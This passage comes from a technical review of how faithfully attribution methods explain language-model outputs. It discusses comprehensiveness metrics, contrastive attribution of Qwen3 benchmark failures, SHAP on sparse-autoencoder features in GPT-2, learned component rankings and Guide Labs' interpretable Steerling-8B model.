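Comprehensiveness separated the methods from chance much less well. On one model, attention, value zeroing and a third method scored below random. On the other, the best method scored 0.520 and random scored 0.499. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but on the model where its lead was larger, the lead came entirely from one question-answering dataset with unusually large values. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM would rank fourth of nine. Huang and Chan also used these same measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines.

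The methods beat the random baseline only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the models need that much context to do the task at all or whether the attributions put the top words in the wrong order. Their tests that restore whole words in ranked order suggest that the order is not the problem, since most methods clearly beat the baseline in those tests on Llama. The rankings seem more reliable than the scores are when interpreted as probabilities.

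Equalizing the average also leaves differences in how widely the scores vary. If a method gives every word nearly the same score, matching π means keeping words almost at random, even if the method ranks them perfectly. Basu and Chakraborty's ICE avoids this problem by using only the ranking and comparing sets of equal size.

### Explaining wrong answers

Attributions that are useful for debugging should help explain the mistakes models make in realistic use. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (agent tasks, with inputs averaging 12,374 tokens), MATH and EvalPlus (programming).

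Analyzing each failure required one wrong token and one right alternative. Four language models proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to correct the answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

Only 17.0% of failures on GAIA2, 19.6% on EvalPlus, 20.8% on IFEval and 40.7% on MATH yielded such a pair. The researchers excluded about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because they could find no suitable alternative token. Many mistakes may develop over several steps, or be beyond a small model's ability whichever token it writes next.

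Tan and colleagues then applied AttnLRP to the logit difference, so that positive relevance supports the wrong token and negative relevance supports the right one. One prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative relevance in this model, but clearly negative relevance in a larger one. Giving too little weight to relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

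On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone revealed a pattern like this in most of the usable cases. Failures on MATH were much harder to explain. In one case, the model had to continue "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1. A heatmap can show that the model used the right numbers, but not how it calculated the power. Many MATH failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance through the model's internal states, layer by layer.

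In 23 of the 57 usable cases analyzed in detail from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heatmap showed no clue. If those cases are typical, a heatmap helped with roughly one in seven of all failures on these three benchmarks.

Even that figure depends on how people interpret the heatmaps. Two annotators judged whether each heatmap revealed the cause, and at first they agreed on only 47% of EvalPlus cases and 50% of MATH cases. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of EvalPlus cases. Such judgments also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

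A masking test gives more direct evidence. On 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. This required masking an average of 1.7 tokens for AttnLRP, 2.0 for a version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants, and 3.7 for gradients. The low numbers suggest that LRP found tokens the mistakes depended on. However, the test had no random control, and the model may have made a different mistake after masking.

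The heatmaps also omit special tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, because these often receive very large relevance. Omitting them makes the other tokens' relevance easier to read, but it can hide a large part of the explanation. In one MATH case, the layer-by-layer analysis traced the wrong choice overwhelmingly to internal biases, chiefly the start marker, and assigned little relevance to the reasoning in the text.

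Tan and colleagues found that relevance became more negative in larger models, especially for failures that those models corrected. They take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. But part of the shift is automatic, because relevance scores roughly sum to the logit difference being explained, which is negative once the model prefers the right token. Much of the change fell on the words of the instruction, which is a more informative finding.

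### Steering features inside a model

Input tokens are often too coarse to explain a model's calculation, so researchers also attribute outputs to internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is a feature, and researchers can check an attribution by strengthening or removing the feature and measuring how the output changes.

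Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these features whether a film-review sentence is positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe. They then selected 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences.

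To measure each feature's effect, they increased its activation at the last token in GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". The table shows rank correlations between the attribution scores and these changes, first ignoring signs and then including them.

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
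| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |

Only the correlations of 0.256, 0.410 and 0.279 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP therefore moderately predicted which features had large effects, but not whether they made GPT-2's output more positive or more negative. The probe weights predicted the direction of the effects, but not which features had large ones.

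Steering tests coefficients, whereas SHAP gives contributions, the same mismatch as in Potyka and colleagues' experiments. For the linear probe, its average score for feature j is

w_j·(mean activation in the test sentences − mean activation in the reference sentences)

Xie and Al-Moubayed used 2,000 test sentences and 100 reference sentences, drawn at random from the same collection. A feature's means over the two sets should be nearly equal, so the sign of their difference is mostly sampling noise. For example, a feature with a weight of +2 and means of 0.30 and 0.32 gets a score of −0.04, even though increasing it makes the probe's prediction more positive. The correlation with direction should therefore be close to zero even if the probe described GPT-2 perfectly.

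The result for size may also arise because activation size affects both the SHAP scores and the steering. Features whose activations vary widely tend to get larger SHAP scores, because their means are noisier. The researchers also steered each feature in proportion to its usual activation, so they steered strongly activated features more. Probe weights do not include activation size in this way. Steering all 116 features by the same amount would show how much of the 0.256 comes from this overlap. The researchers tried equal steering only on samples of 20 features, which are too small to show this.

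Averaging causes much of the problem with direction. When a feature is active in a sentence, its activation is usually above the mean, so its SHAP score for that sentence usually has the same sign as its weight. Xie and Al-Moubayed also removed active features from 100 individual sentences. The correlation with direction was 0.144 for each sentence's own SHAP scores and −0.311 for the averaged scores. The first correlation is still low, but a probe can rely on information that GPT-2 contains and does not use. A faithful explanation of the probe would then mispredict GPT-2's behavior.

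Another test used pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. The researchers scored how well attributions ranked the features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit added a clause such as "it was wonderful" but only 0.520 when it deleted a sentiment word. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a feature silenced by the deletion has an activation of 0 in the edited sentence. Its attribution can then be no larger than its weight times its mean activation, which is small for a rarely active feature.

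### Learning scores from interventions

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn attribution scores from interventions instead of checking the scores against interventions afterwards. They train a ranking of internal components, such as attention heads and neurons. They keep the top-ranked components and replace the others' activations with those from a contrasting input. Training adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original answer, however many components they keep. The method produces one ranking for a whole task, so the ranking is not a local attribution of a single decision.

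On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The score is the share of the full model's logit difference that the kept components preserve, averaged over different numbers of kept components. A set of components that always reproduced the full model would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the partial models favoured the right token over the wrong one much more strongly than the full model did. The method is very good at finding components that support an answer, but a score so far above 1 is not evidence of a closer match to the model. Arora and colleagues recognize that the measure has no upper limit and add another, based on how often the right token outranks the wrong one.

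### Training the model to handle the test

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs go further and change the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** for every intervention in the set, the change in output that the scores predict is within ξ of the actual change.
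- **Validity:** the model's training included the kinds of altered input that the interventions produce.

The running example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3 at (1, 1, 1), shows what the first condition adds. The table gives the smallest tolerance at which each attribution passes with removed features set to 0.

| Attribution | Single features removed | Any set of features removed |
|---|---|---|
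| (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As with infidelity, the better attribution depends on which removals count, so anyone who claims faithfulness has to state them.

The second condition addresses the off-distribution problem. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by reconstructing text in which a mask token replaces random words. To score a token, one masks it and measures how far the output logit falls. This is occlusion with a replacement that the model saw throughout training.

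Masking a word can bias its attribution score even if the model was trained with the mask token. A word that is easy to predict from its neighbours may score close to 0 even if the model uses it. The same can happen when part of an image is replaced with a realistic filling.

Steerling-8B also expresses each logit as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, plus a remainder. This last step is linear, so the contributions are exact, but they do not explain how the text activated the concepts. The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The variable's score would correctly predict the effect of changing it, but a reader would misunderstand what had changed.

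Building such a model takes a lot of extra work. Guide Labs created a library of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, adding concepts caused a small, fixed loss in efficiency.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Both the concepts and the smaller amount of training contribute to this gap, so the scaling experiments better show how much interpretability lowers performance. Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees if developers add interpretability constraints to an existing model by fine-tuning.
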